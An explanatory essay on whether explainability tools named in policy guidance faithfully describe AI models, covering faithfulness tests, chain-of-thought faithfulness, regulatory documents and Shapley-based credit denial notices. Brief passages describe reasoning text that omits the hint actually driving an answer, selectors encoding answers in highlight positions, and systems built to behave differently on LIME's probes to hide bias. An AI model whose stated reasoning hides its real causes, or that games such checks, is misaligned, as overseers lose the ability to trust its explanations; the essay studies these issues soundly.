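# Do the explainability tools named in policy guidance reveal why AI models act?

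## What a faithful explanation is and how it is tested

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to explain why a computer model produced a particular output, such as why a bank's software turned down a loan application or a hospital's software flagged a scan. Regulators, standards bodies and popular guides recommend particular tools for this. Shapley values and LIME score each piece of input information by how much it contributed to the output. Counterfactual explanations state a change to the input that would have changed the output. Saliency maps colour the parts of an image to which the model supposedly responds. Attention displays show numbers from inside a language model that set how much one word draws on another, and reasoning logs store the text that a language model writes before it answers. The explanations these tools produce may not be true of the model, and checking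 whether they are requires first defining what "true of the model" means.

### Models, scores and explanations

A trained model is a function that turns a list of features (an applicant's income and debts, the pixels of an X-ray, the words of a film review) into an output. During training, a program sets this function by adjusting the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. People who test explanations mostly work with a score, written s(x) for an input x, which is higher the more strongly the model supports the output being explained. If a model has classed a film review as positive, the score is the probability it assigns to "positive", and the tester tracks that same probability while feeding the model altered versions of the review. Most of the tests below compare s at the real input with s at an altered one.

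A local explanation covers a single output, for example, that one applicant's debts led to a refusal. A global explanation describes the model's behavior as a whole, for example, that debts weigh more than income across all applicants. The two can differ because a feature that hardly matters over thousands of applications may determine the outcome of one.

Most of the recommended tools are post hoc, meaning a separate procedure examines the model after it has produced an output. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a scorecard that adds up points for answers on a form. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, prefer readable models wherever feasible. But nobody knows how to build a large language model that can be read directly, so post-hoc tools are often the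 only option.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depended on or how the model computed it. It is plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for separating the two, which the field had often conflated. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation is text from a second program, trained to imitate explanations people have written. Nothing in its training ties the text to the computation of the model being explained. A judge might be given such text with a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believe it describes how the model reached that prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case, because the explanation carries legal weight but is only plausible.

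Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over a text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the maps that highlight content words because they look better, and their decisions would improve, even though every map would misdescribe what the model relied on.

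They are equally suspicious of models advertised as readable by design, and argue that this claim needs the same tests as any other. They also doubt that a yes-or-no verdict is much use. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so any tool will go wrong on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They want a way to establish that a tool is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

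Practice lags behind this. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation tools, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. They also had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56% reported a test of faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, so the tests do not all measure the same thing.

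### Three families of test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, took eight published measures and sorted them into three families.

Tests in the correspondence family apply to feature attributions, the lists of scores that tools like LIME produce. They treat each list as a forecast of how the model's output will change when its inputs are altered. If a tool assigns 0.3 to an applicant's debts, removing the debts should lower the output by 0.3. If the output falls by only 0.1, the forecast is off by 0.2. A measure called infidelity squares this error and averages it over many such alterations, so a lower value means a more accurate forecast.

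The other two families need only a set of features, R, that the explanation lists as the ones that mattered. (A tester can turn an attribution into such a set by taking its few highest scorers.) In the dependence family, removing the listed features should lower the score. In the family that Shanklin and colleagues call retained support and invariance, keeping the listed features and discarding the rest should preserve it. The standard formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmark tasks for language models:

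comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

The names are a little misleading. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's score fell sharply when the listed features were removed. Low sufficiency is also good, because it means the listed features alone kept the model's score close to its original value. Comprehensiveness can be negative if the model's score rises after the listed features are removed.

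One of DeYoung and colleagues' results shows how far these measures can differ from human judgement. Their model classed film reviews as positive or negative, and human annotators had marked the passages that supported each label. LIME, which explains an output by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on nearby inputs, picked out words that agreed with the annotators only slightly better than random words did (0.280 against 0.259, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet removing LIME's words lowered the model's score by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words. LIME's highlights were therefore a better guide than random ones to what influenced the model, even though a reader would have found them unconvincing.

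A weakness of removal tests is that the score may drop because the altered input is strange. A review missing a fifth of its words, for example, may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the removal caused the drop in that model, but object that people expect an explanation to show how the model learned to treat the feature as evidence. Training a model on inputs with gaps would make the gaps familiar, but it would also produce a different model from the one being explained.

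### Two toy models

The tests can also directly contradict each other, even with only two features. Suppose A and B are both present in the input, and the score is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The tests can disagree about whether an explanation that lists A and leaves out B is faithful.

| Rule the model follows | A and B present | A removed | Only A kept | Comprehensiveness of "A" | Sufficiency of "A" |
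|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if either is present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (fails) | 0 (passes) |
| Yes only if both are present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (passes) | 1 (fails) |

Under the "either" rule, A alone is enough for a yes, but removing it changes nothing because B is still there. Under the "both" rule, removing A turns the yes into a no, but A alone is not enough for a yes. The explanation is the same in each case, but each test gives opposite results under the two rules.

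A feature that fails comprehensiveness may still be a cause of the output. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest fire preceded by both a dropped match and a lightning strike. If the fire needs both, each is plainly a cause, because without it there would be no fire. If either is enough, removing just one would not prevent the fire, yet it would be odd to conclude that the fire had no cause. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, the match and the lightning are both causes in that case too.

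*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) formally defines sufficient and necessary feature sets, notes that a sufficient set need not be necessary when important features remain outside it, and searches for small sets that come close to passing both tests. In the toy models, this search would return A and B together. That answer is correct for each model, but because it is the same for each, it doesn't show how they differ. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which features can be switched in, don't distinguish the models either, because A and B get one half each under either rule.

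The correspondence test is not conclusive either, because an attribution can look perfect or poor depending on which removals the tester chooses. If the attribution is one half for each feature, the forecast drop from removing both features is 1, which matches the actual drop in each model. The forecast drop from removing A alone is one half, which is too high for the "either" model and too low for the "both" model.

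Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is a general hazard. They construct a model with four features and compare three attributions of the same output. One attribution predicts the effect of removing each single feature exactly, so its infidelity is 0, but its two top-ranked features score worst on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Of the other two attributions, one scores best on sufficiency and the other on comprehensiveness. The model is also well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

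Published comparisons show the same problem beyond the toy cases. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested the features that LIME and SHAP (the family of tools that estimates Shapley values) ranked highest in models of income and credit. They used a search program to alter only a top feature, then everything except that feature, and checked each time whether the output could change. The top features were often neither necessary nor sufficient, a worse result than any in the table above. For written explanations, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two measures of faithfulness gave opposite results on 48% of the cases in a commonsense question-answering dataset, averaged over four language models.

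### Faithful to which claim?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three diagnoses. Researchers may hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people hold rival concepts of fairness, or they may all be measuring one quantity, some of them badly. The third diagnosis, which Shanklin and colleagues favour, is that the requirement is incomplete. Everyone in their sample agrees that a faithful explanation is accurate about the model's behaviour, but a bare list of features doesn't make a definite claim whose accuracy can be checked. Listing "A" may mean that the output would have been different without A, or that A was enough to produce it. Under the "either" rule, the first claim is false and the second is true. Once someone specifies which claim the list makes, there is an answer to whether it is faithful.

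This seems right, and it puts a burden on whoever uses the explanation. They need the claim about dependence to know whether correcting one wrong entry in a file would change the outcome, and the claim about sufficiency to know whether a single fact would have settled the matter regardless of the rest. Shanklin and colleagues decide between such claims by looking at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. They apply this approach to the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse.

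Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), and their concern there applies beyond toy models. The paper examines systems in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The highlight is perfectly faithful by the usual definition, because the predictor received nothing else. But the selector could determine the answer first and encode it in the pattern of the highlight, for instance by marking the beginning of a text for "positive" and the end for "negative". To test whether such signals were available, they trained another classifier on the positions of the highlights, without the words. For one such system, it matched the verdicts on film reviews 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This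 doesn't prove that the predictor used the signal, but it shows that a guarantee about which words went in is much weaker than what most readers would infer from a highlighted text.

### Describing the computation itself

All the measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare look at behaviour, meaning which inputs give which scores. Some researchers also want an explanation to describe correctly how the program computes those scores. For example, one program can apply the "both" rule by multiplying A by B, and another by adding them and checking whether the total reaches two. The two programs give the same score on every input, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart, but the explanation "it multiplied" is true only of the first.

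*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adopts this stricter standard for chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. To be faithful, the text must be a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simplified description whose parts stand for real parts of the process and affect one another in the same way. It can leave out much of the process, but nothing that affected the answer. The paper breaks this standard into four conditions, which can be illustrated with one of its examples. A model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 by finding the third side, 13, and adding the three sides to get 30.

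- *Causal relevance.* Each step must make a difference. If someone replaces "the third side is 13" with its denial and the answer is still 30, the step was idle.
- *Causal dependence.* The answer must come from the stated reasoning. Suppose the question contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model writes out the same tidy steps, ends on 32 and never mentions the hint. Then the steps on the page are not what produced the answer.
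- *Completeness.* The text must disclose every critical cause, though it need not recount every internal operation.
- *Soundness.* The steps must be correct by the standards of the subject, whether that is logic, arithmetic or law.

Soundness differs from the other three conditions because it concerns the quality of the model's reasoning, while they concern whether the text describes that reasoning. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second position is better. If a model reached its answer by a bad argument, a faithful explanation reports that argument, and an overseer would very much want to read it.

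Causal relevance is also harder to test than it looks. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that language models often have several internal routes to the same answer, so when an experimenter blocks one, another takes over. They treat a step as causally irrelevant if deleting it doesn't change the answer. But in the "either" model, removing A changed nothing even though A was enough for the output. If the answer doesn't change, the model didn't need the step, but it may still have used the step when it was there.

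### Three experiments that recur

Nobody can look up the true explanation of a large model's output, so researchers create test cases in which they know part of the explanation.

One test is to replace the numbers a model learned in training with random ones and run the explanation tool again. If the new heat map looks much like the old one, the map cannot have depended on anything the model learned. The standard reference for this test is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues. Passing is only weak evidence that a tool is faithful, because a map can change with the model and still be wrong about it.

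Another test is to plant a known cause. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with text classifiers after noticing that four common tools could disagree sharply about the same sentence. In one film review, one tool gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, and two others gave it the lowest. The researchers invented marker words absent from the original data, inserted them into copies of real examples, and labelled each copy according to its markers alone. Adding these copies made the training set 20% larger. In the simplest version a single marker fixed the label, and in a harder one the order of two markers did. On test texts where only the markers predicted the label, a model trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7%, while a model trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The first model must therefore have been using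 the markers, and a faithful tool should rank them at the top. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with simple markers, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic did remarkably well on one of the two kinds of model. A tool's settings could also make a large difference. The experiment cannot establish how well the tools identify causes that are more diffuse than a planted word.

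The most direct experiment, called an intervention test, is to change the supposed cause and watch the output. Comprehensiveness is a simple case. With written reasoning, the experimenter can edit a step and see whether the answer changes to match. But the model might never have written the edited step, which makes the result hard to interpret, as with deleted words. The experimenter can instead add a hint to the question, confirm that it shifts the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues point out that this test is better at exposing unfaithful reasoning than at confirming faithful reasoning. A model that seldom mentions a hint that moved its answer is leaving out a cause. If it mentions the hint every time, the experimenter has learned only about that hint, and the other steps in the text may still have no effect on the answer.

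## Which tools official guidance names, and what it says of them

Official bodies in the UK, the US and elsewhere have published advice on explaining AI systems, and most of it names particular tools. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), produced the guide *Explaining decisions made with AI* with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Two parts of the guide deal with tools. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* is a chapter for technical teams on choosing and explaining a model, and *Annexe 3* is a table of eleven tools with the limitations of each.

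Three more documents come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes criteria for a good explanation. *Measure*, a chapter of the playbook for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, covers explanation in item 2.9. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues) adapts the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images.

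In finance, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members in more than 200 jurisdictions, published its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025). Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) wrote *Managing explanations*, about banks and insurers, for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published the technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). The table also includes the EU's AI Act for contrast, because it is binding law.

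| Document | Legal force | Tools named | Purpose | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO (UK guide) | Advice on complying with data protection law | Eleven, including SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, heat maps and attention-based systems | Giving people the logic behind decisions about them | Relying too much on the tools may mislead |
| Phillips and colleagues (NIST) | None; research report | SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, saliency maps and others | Setting out principles for measuring explanations | Inaccurate explanations can hide a biased system |
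| NIST (playbook, item 2.9) | Voluntary | Visualisations, model extraction, feature importance | Debugging, monitoring, audit and informing users | Explanations may not summarise complex systems accurately |
| Autio and colleagues (NIST) | Voluntary | Gradient-based attributions, counterfactual prompts, surrogate models and others | Managing the risks of generative AI | None in the action that lists the tools |
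| IAIS | Advice to supervisors; no new requirements | Shapley values, LIME | Showing what influenced premiums and claims decisions | Insurers should document the tools' limitations |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues (BIS) | None; the authors' own views | SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals | Helping financial firms meet rules on managing models | Five limitations, including unfaithful explanations |
| ISO/IEC | Voluntary specification | Local and global post-hoc methods, among other approaches | Meeting the objectives of users, auditors, regulators and others | An annex on concerns and limitations |
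| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | None | Letting people interpret and oversee high-risk systems | Overseers must stay aware that they may over-rely on outputs |

### Legal force

None of the documents that name tools requires anyone to use one. The insurance paper comes closest, though it adds no requirements and only advises supervisors on applying the Insurance Core Principles, the existing international standards for their work. From these, IAIS concludes that supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully. Insurers could do so by deploying only simple systems, or by using complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. Supervisors could also let an insurer deploy a complex system on the condition that it also deploys a tool such as Shapley values or LIME. Insurers must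 therefore explain outcomes, at least where national supervisors follow the advice, but they can do so without such a tool. A supervisor who did require one could easily check that an insurer had installed SHAP, but would find it much harder to check that the scores were right.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines on banks' models, from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, and found that only a couple mention explainability explicitly. The others imply it, for example by expecting a bank's directors to understand its models well enough to challenge them. The Emirati central bank says firms must not consider a model bought from outside fit for purpose if they do not fully understand it.

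The EU's AI Act also requires an outcome without specifying how to achieve it. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions that available interpretation tools may help, but doesn't name any. These duties are not yet in effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Other laws follow the same pattern, including the American rules on credit refusals and the European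 rights to information about automated decisions.

There is a good case for leaving specific tools out of laws, since a statute that named SHAP would be hard to change if SHAP turned out to be a poor choice. But companies will pick a recognised method from the guidance and offer its use as evidence that they comply. The AI Act doesn't make that evidence sufficient, and the guidance doesn't establish that the method is faithful to their particular model.

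Some of the guidance may also change. After the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, ICO and The Alan Turing Institute posted a notice that their guide was under review because of the Act. In a newer notice on the technical pages, ICO says that all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, but doesn't mention the review. NIST is updating its framework and plans to revise the playbook afterwards.

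### Readable models first

The bodies that advise on choosing a model mostly treat these tools as a second choice. NIST recommends using models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, whenever possible. IAIS suggests that insurers consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the tools have limitations.

The ICO gives the most detailed advice, which depends on the type of data. For data about people's demographics, behaviour or social characteristics, the ICO says organisations should choose the most readable model they can and avoid "black boxes", because of the risk of discrimination. Complex models may be more appropriate for biological or physical data, such as for predicting protein structures or steering a vehicle. Data from a phone's sensors or a person's social media posts counts as social data when it supports decisions about individuals. If a credit model uses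 a phone's location, the organisation must also record what that location is supposed to indicate about the borrower.

This advice still leaves room for complex models. The ICO found that some banks and insurers use a readable model for decisions about customers and train a complex "challenger" model on the same data to discover useful features or compare performance. But even a readable type of model can grow too large to understand, as nobody can follow a decision tree with thousands of branches, though every branch can be inspected.

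The documents differ on what to do when only a complex model will do the job. The ICO accepts one only if the added tools explain it well enough for the setting. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would sometimes allow a model that falls short of the standard for explanation, if the shortfall is limited and the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The firm would then need other safeguards, such as close monitoring, human oversight and automatic cut-offs for extreme situations. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest restricting the types of loan covered or setting a stricter minimum.

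The clear advantage of the second approach is that it lets a firm admit that it can't explain a model adequately. If a firm must explain a model before using it, it has a reason to overrate the explanations its tool produces. But the exception depends on the complex model being better. Phillips and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether readable models have to be less accurate, and some argue that in many cases they are just as accurate.

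### What the warnings cover

All of these bodies acknowledge that the tools have limits. The ICO warns that the tools are often imperfect approximations of the original model, or simpler stand-ins that miss some of its complexity. Its annex lists limitations for every tool. A partial dependence plot, for instance, shows how a model's average output changes as one feature changes. If higher income raises the score for one group and lowers it for another, the average may show almost no effect.

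Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations:

- The explanation may not represent the model's actual decision.
- A small change to the input can produce a drastically different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a broader population.
- Nobody has a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

Their list includes both faithfulness and plausibility, along with a reason why firms struggle to tell the two apart. Their remedy is less convincing. They propose that regulators might require several methods, because a single one may not be fully informative. But different tools can contradict each other, as Bastings and colleagues found. Without a rule for settling such conflicts, a firm with four explanations could show its regulator the one it likes best.

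Phillips and colleagues also warn of deliberate deception, in which a developer builds a system that behaves one way on real cases and another way on the altered inputs LIME relies on. LIME's explanation then reflects the behaviour on the altered inputs, and any bias against real applicants stays hidden.

The IAIS insurance paper states twice that insurers should consider and document the tools' limitations, but its sample explanation for customers mentions none. The sample, based on SHAP, tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer can't tell from this whether their driving history raised or lowered the premium, what the insurer compared that history with, or what they would pay with a different car. In another sample in the same table, a chatbot reports that it is 85% confident in its answer, which doesn't explain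 the answer. The ICO handles limitations better, because its checklist asks organisations to make clear to both staff and the people affected that the tools don't give a full picture.

Readers can also draw wrong conclusions from an accurate explanation. ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft had an annex with headings on confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. The specification published that September kept an annex on concerns and limitations.

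### Opposite definitions

Official bodies also disagree about what "explainability" means. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use it for why a model produced an output, and "interpretability" for how the model arrived there, meaning its inner workings. NIST reverses the two, using "explainability" for how a system made a decision and "interpretability" for why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. IAIS is closer to NIST, describing explainability as clarifying how a system arrives at its outcomes.

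This could cause a contract dispute. If a bank orders an "explainable" credit model, the supplier might follow the BIS paper's definition and deliver a list of the features that counted most towards each refusal. The bank could reasonably reply that, under NIST's definition, it had asked for an account of how the system works. A contract or rule can avoid this dispute by dropping both words and stating the question the explanation has to answer.

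The word "why" is too vague for this purpose, because neither official definition specifies whether a feature on the supplier's list was necessary or sufficient for the refusal.

### Who has to check

Phillips and colleagues at NIST come closest to stating the most important requirement, that an explanation be faithful. Their four principles are that a system gives an explanation, its audience can understand it, the explanation is accurate, and the system operates only within the limits of its design and when it is confident enough in its output. Their term for faithfulness is "explanation accuracy", which means that the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process, or both. They distinguish this from whether people understand the explanation and whether the system's decision was right. They describe several ways of testing it, including the removal and randomisation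 tests covered earlier, but they don't choose one, and they note that researchers were still developing measures.

NIST's playbook recommends testing explanations for fidelity, consistency and robustness, among other properties. It also suggests asking users and affected people, before deployment, whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. They can judge clarity, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to asking people about faithfulness also applies to asking them about accuracy. Elsewhere, the playbook recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. Having such assessors test the explanations would be sensible, but both recommendations are voluntary and NIST sets no minimum score.

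For generative AI, NIST recommends applying explainability tools and documenting the results. The compliance-control catalogue myctrl.tools reproduces this recommendation as *Apply and document ML explanation results*. Two of the techniques it lists, altering a prompt and removing words from it, are interventions. If removing a word changes the answer, the result accurately describes the model's behaviour but doesn't show how the model used the word. A surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate the original, needs a further check before anyone can treat its reasons as the original's.

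The ICO suggests that fidelity "may be a suitable primary goal", and it asks organisations whether they have tested that their local tools inform people and don't mislead them. In its checklist, it also asks whether it is clear who in the organisation is responsible for validating the system's explainability, so the check can stay entirely in-house. For surrogate models, the ICO recommends measuring R², the share of the variation in the original model's outputs that the simpler model reproduces, but it sets no minimum value. Phillips and colleagues point out that an explanation can mimic a system's predictions and still mislead people about it, so even a high R² wouldn't rule that out.

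The financial documents are weaker on this. IAIS wants insurers to document the tools' limitations, and auditors and supervisors to receive more technical detail than customers do, but it doesn't ask anyone to test an explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators may need firms to set their own standards of explainability for each use. They also propose frequent stability tests, some by third parties, but these would check whether the model's outputs stay consistent, which they can do even when its explanations are wrong. The ISO/IEC specification has a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. According to its summary, the specification describes methods that organisations can use, so any obligation to apply them would have to come from a law or a contract.

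None of the UK, NIST, insurance or BIS documents combines a compulsory test of faithfulness with a pass mark and a named outside examiner. The lack of a pass mark is partly excusable, because the standard tests can conflict and a single threshold for every tool and purpose would be arbitrary. A regulator could still require a firm to write down each explanation as a claim, with a test that could prove it wrong. For the insurance customer, the claim might be that a clean driving record would have lowered the premium by a stated amount. An examiner with access to the model could check that by changing the record and running the model again.

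## Credit denials explained with Shapley values and LIME

Amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 required American lenders to explain credit denials, long before lenders used machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that denies an application must give the applicant the "principal reasons" or disclose the right to ask for them. Credit is a good place to examine Shapley values and LIME because explanations produced with them have to meet this legal standard.

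### What the notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and publishes an official interpretation of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit a principal reason, even if the applicant would be puzzled to learn that it mattered (the CFPB's example is the age of a car). But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help.

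Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the duty. A lender that must state the basis of its decisions is less likely to discriminate, and an applicant who learns where the application fell short can improve it or correct an error. A lender that gave an innocuous but false reason would defeat both purposes.

The CFPB does not require a particular method for choosing the reasons for a denial, but it describes two that it accepts. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. Both of the methods it describes assume that each factor has its own score, as on a scorecard. A complex model combines all the features into one number, so lenders can use Shapley values to give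 each feature a score.

The CFPB has withdrawn its advice on complex models, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains. Shanklin and colleagues summarise the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) as saying that this duty applies in full to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms for notices. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal notice covered 67 documents, and according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the CFPB's reason was a general policy of not issuing guidance. The CFPB did not dispute what the documents said about the law.

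In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the new rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory results. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept both the notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Two organisations sued over the rule in October. None of the three changes they are challenging, as listed in Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), concerns the notice.

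Bank examiners also have a new framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for AI. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability among the factors a bank may weigh when it classifies a system's risk. The framework leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged and creates no enforceable standards. An examiner can therefore ask how a bank arrives at its reasons for denying credit, but the framework doesn't define what answer is good enough.

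### How a Shapley value is calculated

Lloyd Shapley proposed his values in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, applied them to refused loans. All of them worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It has five steps:

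1. Score the refused applicant with the bank's model. Nair and colleagues prefer to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. Higher log-odds mean a riskier applicant.
2. Choose a reference profile, meaning the record of an applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, so that several measures of past borrowing become "credit history".
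4. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference profile's values to the applicant's, recording how much each switch changes the log-odds. Repeat for every possible order and average each factor's changes.
5. Name the factors with the largest averages as the principal reasons.

The average in step 4 is the factor's Shapley value. For factor k out of K factors, the formula is:

φ(k) = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

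Here S is a set of factors that does not include k, |S| is its size, and the sum covers every such set. The term v(S) is the model's log-odds for a hybrid applicant who has the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference profile's values for everything else. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. The Shapley values always add up to the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference profile.

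With K factors, a full calculation scores 2^K hybrids, so ten factors require 1,024 runs of the model. Nair and colleagues call this version Baseline Shapley. It takes less computation than standard SHAP because it compares the applicant with one profile instead of averaging over many possible values of the missing features.

None of this is necessary if the model adds up a separate contribution from each factor. The share of the shortfall due to income is then the difference between the points for the applicant's income and the points for the reference income, regardless of the order in which the factors are considered. But when factors interact, somebody has to decide how to divide an effect that two of them produce jointly.

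### A refusal with a joint cause

Shanklin and colleagues give an example where this division matters. A short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

The total is 9.5. Credit history adds nothing in the half of all orders where it switches before utilisation, and adds 4 in the half where it switches after it, so its Shapley value is 2. Utilisation also has a value of 2, by the same calculation. A notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries.

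Suppose the reference profile has log-odds of −9 and the bank refuses anyone above −3, which is about a 5% chance of default. The applicant's log-odds are 0.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Log-odds after correcting this factor alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | −3.5 | Approved |
| High utilisation | 2 | −3.5 | Approved |
| Delinquency | 3 | −2.5 | Refused |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | −2 | Refused |

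Correcting either of the two factors the notice omits would get the loan approved, but correcting just one of the factors it names would not. If the credit bureau had misreported the utilisation figure, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The arithmetic is right, so whether the notice is faithful depends on what "principal reason" means. The notice is faithful if a principal reason is a factor with one of the largest shares of the shortfall, but not if it is a deficiency whose correction would help most. Shanklin and colleagues find support for both readings and conclude that the regulation does not specify which applies. The Shapley values at least count the joint effect only once, whereas the four individual corrections add up to 13.5, more than the whole shortfall.

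Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not solve the problem either. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if either of two factors were enough to trigger the penalty, as in the "either" toy model, both would score zero. A notice could then omit the largest single cause of the refusal.

A longer notice would help in this case, since four reasons would cover everything. Letting applicants see their data would also help. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a Colorado law taking effect on 1 January will require banks to show customers all the data an AI used to deny a loan, and to offer a way to correct it. The applicant could then spot the wrong utilisation figure without the notice, but could not tell how much it mattered.

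### Different rules, identical scores

The "either" and "both" toy models get the same Shapley values, and working through each order in which A and B can be added shows why. Both models output 0 for the reference profile, which has neither A nor B.

| Order of switching | "Either": A adds | "Either": B adds | "Both": A adds | "Both": B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
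| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

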